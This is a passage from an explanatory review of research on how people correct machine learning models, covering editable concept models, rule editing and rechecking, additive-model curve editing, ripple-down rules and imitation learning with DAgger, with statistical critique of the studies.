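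Most people have dealt with suspicious emails, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. In the bird task, few people can tell the sparrows apart, but almost anyone can check for a striped chest. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails. Each model used only six concepts, to keep the mental load low.

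Participants worked under one of four conditions. The first group had no support, and the second saw only the model's label. The third saw the label and six boxes, one for each concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The fourth saw the same display and could click a box to switch its concept on or off, after which the model recomputed its label.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
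|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| *Model alone, on the items shown* | *80%* | *80%* |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, only the two concept conditions were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone.

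The comparison between fixed and editable concepts matters most for correction, because the two conditions differ only in whether participants could make changes. With editable concepts, accuracy was about one point higher on birds and the same on emails, and neither result was close to significant. Showing the concepts did seem to help on emails that the model got wrong. Participants with fixed concepts judged 68% of those emails correctly, while participants who saw only the label judged 55% correctly.

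### The team against the model

In the editable condition of the bird study, participants were right on 60% of the birds that the model had misclassified, so their repair rate was 60%. They were right on 89% of the birds that it had classified correctly, so their false-override rate was 11%. The formula for team accuracy gives

0.80 + (0.20 × 0.60) − (0.80 × 0.11) = 0.832.

For every 100 birds, participants repaired 12 errors and introduced about 9, so the team beat the model by only about three percentage points. Participants corrected the model's wrong answers at 5.5 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. When a model is right 80% of the time, that ratio must exceed 4 for the team to beat it. Bogani and colleagues compared the four conditions with one another and did not test whether the team's margin over the model could be due to chance.

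Support also evidently led some participants to follow the model into mistakes they would not have made by themselves. The averages imply that people with no support correctly identified about 69% of the birds that the model got wrong, compared with about 55% for people given the label alone and 50% for those given fixed concepts. Editable concepts may have limited this effect, at 60%. But none of these differences was significant, and the model misclassified only four of the 20 photographs in the pool, so these results could easily change with a different four.

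The 80% accuracy was a design choice. On its full test set, the email model was right 92.3% of the time. Participants with fixed concepts kept about 87% of the model's right answers and corrected 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, team accuracy on the full test set would be about 85%, seven points below the model alone. The rates might not hold, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult emails, and people would probably override fewer right answers on easy ones. Still, the finding that people improved on the email model depends on showing them more of its errors than they would normally see.

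### How people used the controls

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones, compared with 22% and 9% on emails. Even on birds, the easier case, they left about two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

By the break-even rule, if participants left their changes in place, the bird edits would make a concept list more accurate when fewer than about 87% of its values were already right, and the email edits would do so when fewer than about 71% were. Across the full test sets, the bird detector matched the dataset's labels on roughly 60% of values and the email detector on roughly 90%. The bird edits therefore almost certainly improved the concept values, while the email edits probably moved them further from the labels on balance. But language models produced the email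 labels, so a participant who disagreed with one wasn't necessarily wrong.

Participants' final answers followed the same pattern. On birds, they were right in 88% of the cases where they edited at least one concept and 79% of those where they edited none, a significant difference. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

More than a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird analysis, accuracy in the editable condition rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the label alone was barely significant (p = 0.049). Their conclusion that the interactive part of the model is especially helpful depends heavily on this result.

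The people who clicked had selected themselves. Random assignment makes the four groups comparable, but excluding the people who never clicked removes some of the least engaged participants from one group and leaves their counterparts in the others. The remaining participants might have scored 86% even without the boxes, because they looked at the photographs more carefully.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their supplementary figures make this reply less convincing. On birds, the exclusion raised the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) in the editable condition from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people with no support. On emails, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, a smaller but not trivial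 increase. Since editing emails had no measurable benefit, that increase looks like the effect of keeping the more careful people.

Comparing each participant's edited and unedited birds gives better evidence that editing itself helped. Among participants who edited at least one bird, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high on the birds they edited as on the ones they didn't. A person's general diligence can't explain this difference, but participants chose which birds to edit and may have chosen the ones whose features they could see most clearly. Even after the exclusion, the people who edited were not significantly more accurate than those who saw fixed concepts.

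Editing may have a more modest use in keeping people from rejecting a right answer because of a wrong concept. In Bogani and colleagues' exploratory analysis of birds that the model classified correctly, people who saw fixed concepts tended to reject the right label more often as the number of wrong concepts rose. The number of wrong concepts made almost no difference when people could edit them. Someone who sees "crested head" marked as present for a bird with no crest can switch it off, see that the label stays the same, and go on trusting the label. The two conditions differed only slightly (p = 0.042), and no photograph in this analysis had more than two wrong concepts.

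The bird study also lost 209 of its 551 participants to exclusions, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group with no support and only nine were in the editable group. The people left in the unsupported group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was. To fill the gaps, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random, but the results were the same without them.

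### When better concepts do not give better answers

In the bird study, participants' edits and final answers improved together. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that the two do not always improve together. They ran one study with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had dermatology expertise, and another with 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students.

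Each dermatology participant decided whether the growth in each of ten photographs was a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The model was right on seven of the ten. It displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider participants could move. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

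The participants were right 78.3% of the time, about eight points better than the model. Nobody diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the participants might have done just as well unaided. No group saw the diagnosis alone or concepts they could not adjust, so the study also cannot separate the effects of the model's advice, its concepts and the sliders. The seven people who moved a slider averaged 78.6%, and the five who did not averaged 78.0%. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

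The lay participants played Blackjack, and the researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide. Everyone played one game alone and then 14 with a model's suggestions. One version of the model chose the right move for 98.9% of its test hands. The researchers lowered another version's accuracy to 81.3% by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. The eight groups of 13 participants differed in which version they used and how much of its reasoning they could see or edit.

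People who saw only the strong model's suggested move played correctly 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw its concepts. With the weak model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the benefit of seeing concepts was significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Editing the concepts brought no significant further benefit. Of the 52 people who could edit, 23 did. Among those without saliency maps, people who edited the strong model's concepts scored slightly lower than those who didn't (83.8% against 86.6%), while people who edited the weak model's concepts scored higher (84.3% against 75.7%).

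These groups are tiny and self-selected, but their results match what the break-even rule predicts. Every group that worked with the strong model did worse than the model did on its test hands. The model made so few mistakes that people had little to fix and many chances to introduce errors.

Furby and colleagues then repeated the usual simulated test with people's own edits in place of the dataset's true values. In the dermatology study and with the weak Blackjack model, the edited concept values were generally at least as accurate as the original ones. But only the weak Blackjack model gave better answers with the edited values, and the other models' answers were often worse. In the dermatology study, only 14 of 93 slider movements changed the model's diagnosis.

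They attribute this to a mismatch between the weight that people give to a concept and the weight that the model gives it. For example, suppose a predictor computes

total = 0.5 + black − 2 × scale

and diagnoses melanoma if the total is above zero. It counts scale heavily against melanoma because most of the scaly growths in its training photographs were harmless. Now it receives a photograph of a melanoma that is both black and scaly. The encoder largely misses both features and outputs 0.2 for "black" and 0.1 for "scale". The total is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the diagnosis is right.

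A dermatologist who considers the colour much more important than the scale sets "black" to 1. The total rises to 1.3 and the diagnosis stays the same. The dermatologist then sets "scale" to 1, which lowers the total to −0.5, and the model now classifies the melanoma as harmless. Both edits were accurate, but the encoder's errors had been hiding a fault in the predictor. Fixing it requires changing the weight on "scale", which no slider in the study could do.

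Furby and colleagues point to earlier work that supports this explanation. According to their summary, Barker, Collins and colleagues found in *Selective Concept Models* (2023) that a model did worse with the concepts people identified in an image than with those it identified itself. However, leakage would produce the same results, and the study did not test for it.

A simpler explanation is that many of the edits were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 edits in the dermatology study and 160 of the 243 in Blackjack as adjustments, meaning that the participant moved a slider to an intermediate value or moved it more than once. Many of these participants were probably exploring how the model's output would change. This seems especially likely in Blackjack, where the concepts describe the player's total and the dealer's cards, which is most of the information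 needed to choose the right move. A predictor that is nearly always right on such hands can't be weighting the concepts very badly. The weak model's errors came from misidentifying cards, which concept corrections can fix.

The sliders may have added to the confusion. Bogani and colleagues criticise them because the Blackjack concepts were either true or false, so it is unclear what a player would mean by setting "the dealer has a ten" to 0.6. For that reason, their own interface only let people switch concepts on or off.

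Furby and colleagues also argue that interventions helped the dermatology participants trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they moved a slider, close to its actual accuracy of 70%, and on 81.8% of the others. But the disagreement could have come first, since a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to move a slider.

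### Other studies with real correctors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, tested a model that distinguishes three kinds of tumour at the back of the eye. Eight eye doctors at a Beijing hospital made diagnoses first alone and then with the model's top concepts, whose scores they could adjust. The six trainees' average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5%. The two senior specialists scored 91.4% both times.

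The trainees always did the aided reading second, so some of their improvement could have come from a second look at the case. Wu and colleagues also did not separate the effect of adjusting the scores from that of seeing them. The model alone was right 94.5% of the time, so accepting every diagnosis would have raised the trainees' accuracy by about 29 points more than using their own judgement did. The model's advice helped the trainees, but there is no sign that their input improved its diagnoses.

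Furby and colleagues describe two related experiments with different results. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (2023), Mysore, Jasim and colleagues let people edit the concepts that a system used to recommend documents to them, and the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. In a 2024 workshop paper, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues let people choose which parts of a photograph an image classifier should focus on. They labelled 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw the classifier's fixed predictions, and they often agreed with the classifier whether or not it was right.

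People know their own interests better than a recommender does, so their edits give it information it lacks. Someone who can't identify a bird has no such advantage over a classifier, unless the task breaks down into features they can check.

### Where the benefits appeared

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to verify, and people use the controls. Their results fit this conclusion, but the bird and email tasks differed in both familiarity and how clear their concepts were, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered, or whether both did.

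The tasks also differed in how much correct concept values could improve accuracy, which could explain much of the result. The researchers tested each predictor with the dataset's true concept values in place of the detector's. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100% for the birds, but only from 92.3% to about 93% for the emails. Even perfect corrections could barely have improved the email model, because most of its errors came from the predictor or from information that the six concepts leave out.

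The perfect score on birds is less impressive because the true concept values in this dataset reveal the species. A simulated corrector gains almost 19 points from them. Real people with the same controls scored about three points higher than the model on the study's photographs, whose concept labels the researchers checked by eye.

The Blackjack results fit this condition too, since edits improved the model's answers only when its errors came from misreading the cards. If supplying the true concept values corrects few of a model's wrong answers, reviewers' time is better spent improving the predictor or adding concepts the model lacks.

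## Can people repair a learned set of rules?

When a model detects every feature correctly and still gives the wrong answer, someone has to change how it combines the features. This is hard to do from a table of weights, but people can read an if-then rule, disagree with it and rewrite it. A rule also applies to every case that meets its conditions, so a set of rules shows how the model behaves overall. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to give models feedback, describes this overall view as a key advantage over explanations of single predictions. But because a rule applies so broadly, one careless edit can change the answer in thousands of cases the editor has never seen.

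### Where the rules come from

The simplest source of rules is the data. A tree-learning program picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, splits the cases by the answer, and repeats this within each group. The resulting decision tree is the whole model, and each path through it is a rule.

Developers can extract rules from a neural network by distillation. They run the network on many cases and train a tree to reproduce its answers instead of the true ones, which produces a simplified copy of the network. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built small trees this way for three tasks, and the trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases. On the rest, the tree's rules explain an answer that the network didn't give.

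A language model can also write the rules. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) gave one a task description and some labelled examples, and it wrote text patterns, such as one that matches dates. Ordinary software then applies the patterns. In their test, applying them took 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1,500 for asking the language model directly.

### One edit to a small tree

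Suppose a tree classifies house prices as high or low. It first tests living area and labels any house of at least 180 square metres "high". It then labels a smaller house "high" if its build quality grade is at least 9, and "low" otherwise.

A reviewer sees house A, which is large and shabby. The tree predicts a high price, but the house sold for a low one. The reviewer adds a question to the first branch, so that the tree now labels a large house "high" only if its grade is at least 7.

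| House | Area (m²) | Grade | True price | Original tree | Large houses need grade 7 | Large houses need grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 4 | Low | High (wrong) | Low | Low |
| B | 260 | 6 | High | High | Low (wrong) | High |
| C | 210 | 8 | High | High | High | High |
| D | 120 | 9 | High | High | High | High |
| E | 110 | 6 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The edit fixes house A and breaks house B, so the tree gets four of the five houses right both before and after. In the earlier formula, the repair rate is 100% and the false-override rate is 25%. Their ratio is 4, which is the break-even point for a model that is right 80% of the time. A threshold of 5 would have fixed A without breaking B, but a reviewer looking only at house A would have no reason to choose 5 over 7, because A's grade of 4 fails both tests.

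When there are only two possible answers, reversing the model's answer for a whole group of cases corrects every error in the group but makes every right answer wrong. The edit raises accuracy only if the model was wrong on more than half of the group. Reviewers can't infer that from the one error they saw, and they may have defined the group by guessing a threshold.

### Getting the edit into the model

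Replacing a rule in a decision tree is enough if the tree is the model itself, but if the tree was distilled from a neural network, editing it doesn't change the network. Developers then need another way to make the same change in the network.

Chen and colleagues' system, CoExplain, compiles the edited tree into a new network. Each question becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". The next layer combines the conditions along each path. If *p* and *q* are 1 for true conditions and 0 for false ones, the network computes "*p* and *q*" as

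max(0, *p* + *q* − 1),

which equals 1 only when both are true. The last layer adds up the paths that lead to the same answer and caps the total at 1. For house B, "area at least 180" gives 1 and "grade at least 7" gives 0, so the path to "high" gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and the network answers "low", just as the edited tree does. In practice CoExplain replaces each sharp yes-or-no step with a smooth curve, because the network could not otherwise learn from data. A house close to a threshold therefore gets a value between 0 and 1.

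The point of compiling the tree is that the machine can then improve it. In the cautious mode, training changes only the thresholds. On the five houses above, it could lower the grade threshold from 7 to 5 and so rescue house B. In the more ambitious mode, training can also add, remove and rearrange questions. To keep the result near the person's version, CoExplain minimises

loss = *L*_data + λ_b*L*_behaviour + λ_t*L*_topology.

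The first term measures errors on the training data, the second measures disagreement with the outputs of the person's tree, and the third estimates how many insertions, deletions and changes separate the two trees. Users set the two λ values with sliders and can lock a threshold so that training doesn't change it. The system then distils the retrained network into a new tree for them to read. The new network starts with only what the tree contains, so anything else the old network had learned is lost unless training recovers it.

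Another option is to change the training data. *AIMEE* (2022) presents a tool that uses a person's rules to preprocess the data, so that a retrained model will reflect those rules. For the house edit, a developer could relabel every large house below grade 7 as "low" and train again. The tool is intended for cases such as loan approvals, where a regulation changes before anyone has collected data under the new rules. How closely the retrained model follows the rule depends on how well it learns from the altered examples.

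The last option is to override the model's decisions as cases arrive, without retraining it. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) describes a layer of user-edited rules that sits on top of a model. The edits cover a small part of the decisions, and the model handles the rest. An edit takes effect immediately and is easy to withdraw. But as overrides accumulate, a reader has to study both the model and the layer to know what the system will do.

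### The CoExplain study

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 university students, few of whom had relevant expertise. Fifteen could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit the rules by hand, and 14 could edit them with the machine's help. Each student worked on three tasks: predicting whether someone has a high income, a house has a high price, or a patient has heart disease. The models used only four or five features per task.

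The researchers deliberately created disagreement between the participants and the model. They split the income and heart-disease data by gender and the house data by the age of the house, then trained the model on one part. From the other part they derived a "guideline rule", which they gave participants as background knowledge and a starting point for their own rules.

| | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
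|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data the guideline came from | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing operations | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time | – | 7.18 min | 3.36 min |

Editing made the model much more accurate on the guideline's data and much less accurate on the model's original data. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because the interface had a significant effect on accuracy on the original data but no significant overall effect on the guideline's data, where results varied greatly between tasks. Machine assistance cut editing time by 53%.

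Chen and colleagues describe the gains as better "alignment" between the AI and its users. In this study, alignment meant agreement with the guideline, a rule that the researchers had generated from data and given to participants. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have achieved a perfect distance of zero by copying the guideline, while an expert who rejected part of it would have appeared less aligned. The study shows that people can transfer a rule they have been given into a model, which is useful when the rule is a sound clinical guideline or a new regulation. It doesn't test whether people's own knowledge improves a model.

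Whether the edits were worth making depends on which cases the model will be used on. By the averages above, manual editing improves overall accuracy only if more than about 47% of future cases resemble the guideline's data. For assisted editing the figure is about 26%, because it preserved more of the model's accuracy on its original data. A hospital that trained a model on men and now wants to use it mainly for women might accept lower accuracy on men. If it meant to keep using the model for men, it would need to test the edited model on them too.

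Participants who could edit were also much better at predicting the model's answers. With the tree in view, they predicted between 88% and 94% of answers correctly, depending on the task and version, while the read-only group predicted between 62% and 77%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to learning by doing. But the editors were predicting a model that followed their own rules, and one said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group had to predict an unfamiliar model that conflicted with the guideline they had just studied. The tree on their screen matched the network on about 97% of cases, so many of them evidently did not follow it.

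The researchers also compared editing with the more usual method of labelling examples, but no person did any labelling. On the heart-disease task, software labelled patients according to the guideline, and the model needed 148 labels to match the accuracy CoExplain's users had achieved. At 6.6 seconds per label, that would take a person about 16 minutes. The comparison favours editing when someone already has a rule to enter, but it leaves out the time needed to work out the rule.

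### Sensible rules and difficult thresholds

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues had 14 students think aloud while writing and editing rules in a basic editor. The editor showed each rule's accuracy, and the guideline rules scored higher than the students' own. Most students still preferred rules that made sense to them. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

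This preference can be reasonable, as the earlier example of leaves in parrot photographs suggests. But a student's idea of what raises house prices is weaker evidence than thousands of sales. The study can't show whether the students were right to trust their own logic, because it didn't test their rules in a new setting where the guideline might have failed.

The students had particular trouble with thresholds. They could say that high cholesterol is bad for the heart, but they did not know what number to enter, so they tried values near a first guess and watched the accuracy change. Several found this tedious, and one started her rules over after four rounds. They wanted the software to suggest numbers without changing the structure of their rules, which is what CoExplain's cautious mode does. In the main study, participants accepted about 90% of the software's suggested edits. Some of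 the assisted group's advantage may therefore come more from the software's optimisation than from the students' judgement.

These 14 students appear to be the same people as the manual-editing group in the main study, because the participant labels match and the paper analyses the prediction trials from the first and second studies together. If so, the manual group took part before the assisted version existed. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that participants were randomly assigned to the three versions, and it weakens the comparison between manual and assisted editing.

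### Redrawing the curves of an additive model

Thresholds are awkward partly because they make a prediction jump. A 179-square-metre house and a 180-square-metre house may get opposite answers. A generalised additive model avoids this problem by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results:

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

Here *x*₁ might be a patient's age, and *f*₁ would be the curve showing how much each age adds to the predicted risk. A person can redraw the curve for age without changing the curve for blood pressure.

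Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool for editing a model's curves with a mouse. Users can flatten part of a curve, smooth a bump or force a section to rise steadily. Two physicians on the research team helped edit models that predict sepsis treatment in children and death from pneumonia.

The pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because patients with asthma got care sooner, which improved their outcomes in the training data. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might deny these patients the care that had kept them alive. The team set the effect of asthma to zero, which they called a cautious edit because asthma may well raise the risk.

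The same model's predicted risk also fell sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The physicians had no good evidence that such patients were safer, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The tool showed that the edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into it, that these 28 were disproportionately women, and that two correct predictions became false alarms. The team accepted the false alarms because they considered a missed case much worse.

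These examples are demonstrations by the tool's makers. They show what a thoughtful edit looks like, but not how often physicians would edit well by themselves. In their user study, Wang and colleagues instead had seven data scientists try the tool on a model of loan repayment and rate it. The average rating for ease of use was 6.14 out of 7, and all seven gave the tool full marks for enjoyment. They had responded to an advertisement on the website of a software library for such models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

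They also disagreed about what to fix, though all of them could read the loan model's curve. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them because having no debt should not lower a person's score. Another left the pattern in place, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

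*AIMEE* (2023) reports two studies with 23 participants in total. Participants interpreted the tool's rules correctly and described where they found rules helpful and where they didn't. Their accuracy may not carry over to formal specifications, which are harder to read. People must understand a rule to edit it well, but their correct interpretations don't show that the edited models performed better.

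### Ripple-down rules

An older method limits the damage an edit can do by leaving existing rules in place. With ripple-down rules, an expert who finds a wrong answer adds an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system stores the case that prompted the exception. The exception applies only to cases that reach that rule. In the house example, the result might be:

- If the area is at least 180, answer "high" (stored case: house B).
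  - Except if the grade is below 5, answer "low" (stored case: house A).

The system checks later edits against the stored cases. Suppose the expert first proposes "except if the grade is below 7". The system finds that this exception would also apply to house B, which the original rule got right, so the expert has to find a feature that separates the two houses. Either a grade below 5 or an area below 200 would work. The expert only has to explain how the two houses differ, without rereading the full set of rules.

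Pathology laboratories have used the method for decades to add comments to test results. In one early system, a staff pathologist without programming skills added more than 950 rules in nine months as part of routine duties. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues examined years of activity logs from a company that supplies such systems. Experts were still adding rules years after a system went into use, and they could add one very quickly regardless of how large or old the rule set was. This is impressive because maintenance problems had held back earlier expert systems.

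Beamtree (2023), which sells the RippleDown system, gives figures for 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. Their 185 rule sets processed more than 7.5 million reports, and 85.4% went out without a pathologist checking them. People had to look at the remaining 1.1 million or so. Some contained patterns that the system did not recognise, and others met a rule for results that a pathologist had asked to see.

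This is the longest and largest record of people correcting rules at work, but it measures activity and workload rather than accuracy. The vendor's figure shows how far laboratories trusted their rules, but a report that goes out unchecked may still be wrong. To find out whether that trust was justified, independent pathologists would need to review a sample of the unchecked reports.

Experts may have kept adding rules because they were extending a good system to new tests, or because they were fixing mistakes that earlier corrections had missed. Each exception is narrow, so an expert may have to make much the same correction in several places.

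Controlled comparisons are rare because experts' time is expensive. *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation* (Cao and Compton, 2005) compared three variants of the method using simulated experts. The simulated experts' mistakes were modelled on an analysis of the kinds of errors people make. Such tests can compare the variants, but they can't show how often a tired pathologist would pick the wrong distinguishing feature.

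Stored cases don't help when a new case is unlike any the experts have seen. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system should detect when a case is outside its competence and refer it to an expert. The expert can then add a rule before the system makes the same mistake many times.

### Edits that fix one case and harm others

Some recent experiments measured how an edit affects cases other than the one that prompted it. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo studied nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced health workers and students. A neural network rated the arm movements of stroke patients. Participants corrected its ratings and chose or adjusted rules with thresholds for particular movements. The rules then modified the network's output for one patient.

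Each participant used two versions of the editor. Both previewed how an edit would affect accuracy, and one also showed how it would shift patients' positions on a map of similar cases. Edits improved performance for the patient in question by 11.5 points with the simpler preview and by 36.4 points with the map. But when Lee and Teo pooled the feedback across patients, the edits made with the simpler preview improved performance by only 2.4 points, and those made with the map reduced it by 5.1 points.

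That is probably because the better edits were more closely fitted to how one patient moves. A threshold for how far a particular patient leans may be wrong for someone of a different height or with a different injury. The local gain may also be larger than usual, because participants edited cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong, which left more room for improvement.

The remedy in that setting is to keep each patient's rules separate. Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, offer a softer version of this idea. A person writes a rule for a case that the model got wrong, and the system can give the rule more weight in cases that resemble the original. It then blends the rules' verdict with the old model's:

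final score = α × (old model) + (1 − α) × (people's rules).

With α near 1, the rules can tip only close decisions, and with α near 0 they take over.

In a simulation with artificial data, the old model was right on almost every familiar case and wrong on almost every new one. Retraining it on simulated experts' labels for the new cases fixed all of them, but accuracy on the familiar cases fell from 99.5% to zero. Adding simulated experts' rules instead gave 88% accuracy on the new cases and 100% on the familiar ones. The simulated experts had seen examples of both kinds, so they could easily write rules that covered both.

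Nikitin and Kaski then asked ten people to write rules for similar artificial data. Accuracy on the new cases rose from 0% to 99.8%, with no significant loss on the familiar ones. In a more realistic test, ten people saw product reviews along with the right answers and wrote 281 rules for telling positive reviews from negative ones. The rules helped a model trained on film reviews judge reviews in most other product categories better than it did with no feedback or with labels alone. People's rules can therefore generalise beyond the cases that prompted them, at least when the people know the right answer and the useful clues are familiar words.

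### Rechecking stored cases before accepting an edit

The general safeguard is to test every proposed edit on stored cases with known answers and reject it if it does more harm than good. RuleChef does this automatically. When a rule fails, a language model proposes a patch, and the system tests it on examples the model has not seen. The system keeps the patch if either overall performance holds up or precision (the share of detections that are correct) improves.

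Kovács and colleagues tested this check on the task of finding personal information in court decisions. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with the share of true items found. For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, the language model's first set of rules scored 74.2. Patching the rules without the check lowered the score to 63.2, because the patches fitted little beyond the failures they were meant to fix. Patching with the check raised the score to 83.5. No people took part, but a person who patches rules one failure at a time could easily make the same mistake.

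The researchers also tried human feedback, though they gave it themselves. They read the learned rules, picked three faulty ones and wrote one sentence about each. For example, they pointed out that "1432/03" is a case number and not a quantity. One round of repair took 92 seconds.

| Type of item | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities (received feedback) | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Case numbers and other codes (received feedback) | 45.4 | 48.8 |
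| People's names (received feedback) | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates (no feedback) | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Nationalities, professions and similar (no feedback) | 40.4 | 37.7 |

In the first result, one sentence produced a large improvement. The other changes are small, and scores vary by about 3 points from run to run, so the loss in the last row may be due to chance. It could also be a side effect, since a check on overall performance will accept a patch that harms one type of item if the others gain enough. Testing each type separately would catch this. The people who built the system wrote all three sentences, so these results are weak evidence of how well a lawyer or a clerk would do.

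A recheck can find only the harm that its cases reveal. If an edit spoils a share *q* of all cases and the stored set contains *n* cases drawn at random, the chance that the check sees no damage at all is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If an edit spoils 1% of cases, a random set of 100 cases will include none of the spoiled ones 37% of the time, and a set of 300 will include none 5% of the time. Damage confined to a small group is harder to find. Wang and colleagues' edit for patients over 100 affected only 28 people in 5,000, so a random sample of 100 would have included none of them more than half the time. The stored cases in ripple-down rules come from past mistakes and corrections rather than random sampling, so they are useful for catching an edit that undoes an earlier one but give a poor estimate of how much harm an edit does overall.

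The check also assumes that the stored answers represent what people want from the model. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma survived more often. A recheck on those patients would count against the physicians' edit, even though the edit corrects a dangerous mistake about why they survived. In the CoExplain study, the average manual edit would have failed a recheck on the model's original data but passed one on the guideline's data.

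An automatic pass or fail is therefore too crude for edits that deliberately depart from the data. Showing the editor which stored cases would change is more useful, and GAM Changer does this by listing the patients an edit affects. A physician can then decide whether two new false alarms among patients over 100 are acceptable. In the house example, the reviewer would see house B switch from "high" to "low" and would probably lower the threshold.

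## How do people correct what an agent has learned to do?

Rechecking stored cases works for rules because the cases stay the same whatever the rules predict. House B, for example, has the same area and grade under every version of the tree. But an agent's policy partly determines which situations the agent meets, so a correction can lead to situations that no stored case covers. If a reviewer stops the nature-reserve camera from shutting down after pigeons appear, it will film for longer. By evening its battery may be lower than it ever was in training, and the reviewer can't tell from the old cases what the camera will do then.

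### How small errors compound

The simplest way to train an agent is to have it copy a person, which is a form of imitation learning. For example, a person drives a kart around a track while the system records each camera image and the steering at that moment, and a model learns to predict the steering from the image. The person stays near the middle of the track, so nearly all the training images come from there. When the model steers slightly wrong, the kart drifts towards the edge, where the camera images are unlike most of the training images. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the kart further off course.

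An agent's mistakes can add up quickly. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while its surroundings are familiar. At best, it recovers immediately, but at worst, one mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong actions if it never recovers | Expected wrong actions if it recovers immediately |
|---|---|---|
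| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.0 |

If the agent never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples the number of wrong actions. A classifier with a 1% error rate doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result. Let *T* be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be how often the copy disagrees with the expert in the situations that the expert visits. Then

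cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε.

This is a worst case, but some tasks really do produce errors that grow with the square of their length.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

More recordings of good driving don't help much, because they rarely show how to get back from the edge of the track. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples:

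1. The expert performs the task, and a model learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The model performs the task, and the system records every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The system adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developer keeps the model that does best in a final test.

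In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor first model doesn't spend all its time stuck in one place.

With enough rounds and data, the guarantee improves to

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *uT*ε_N + a constant.

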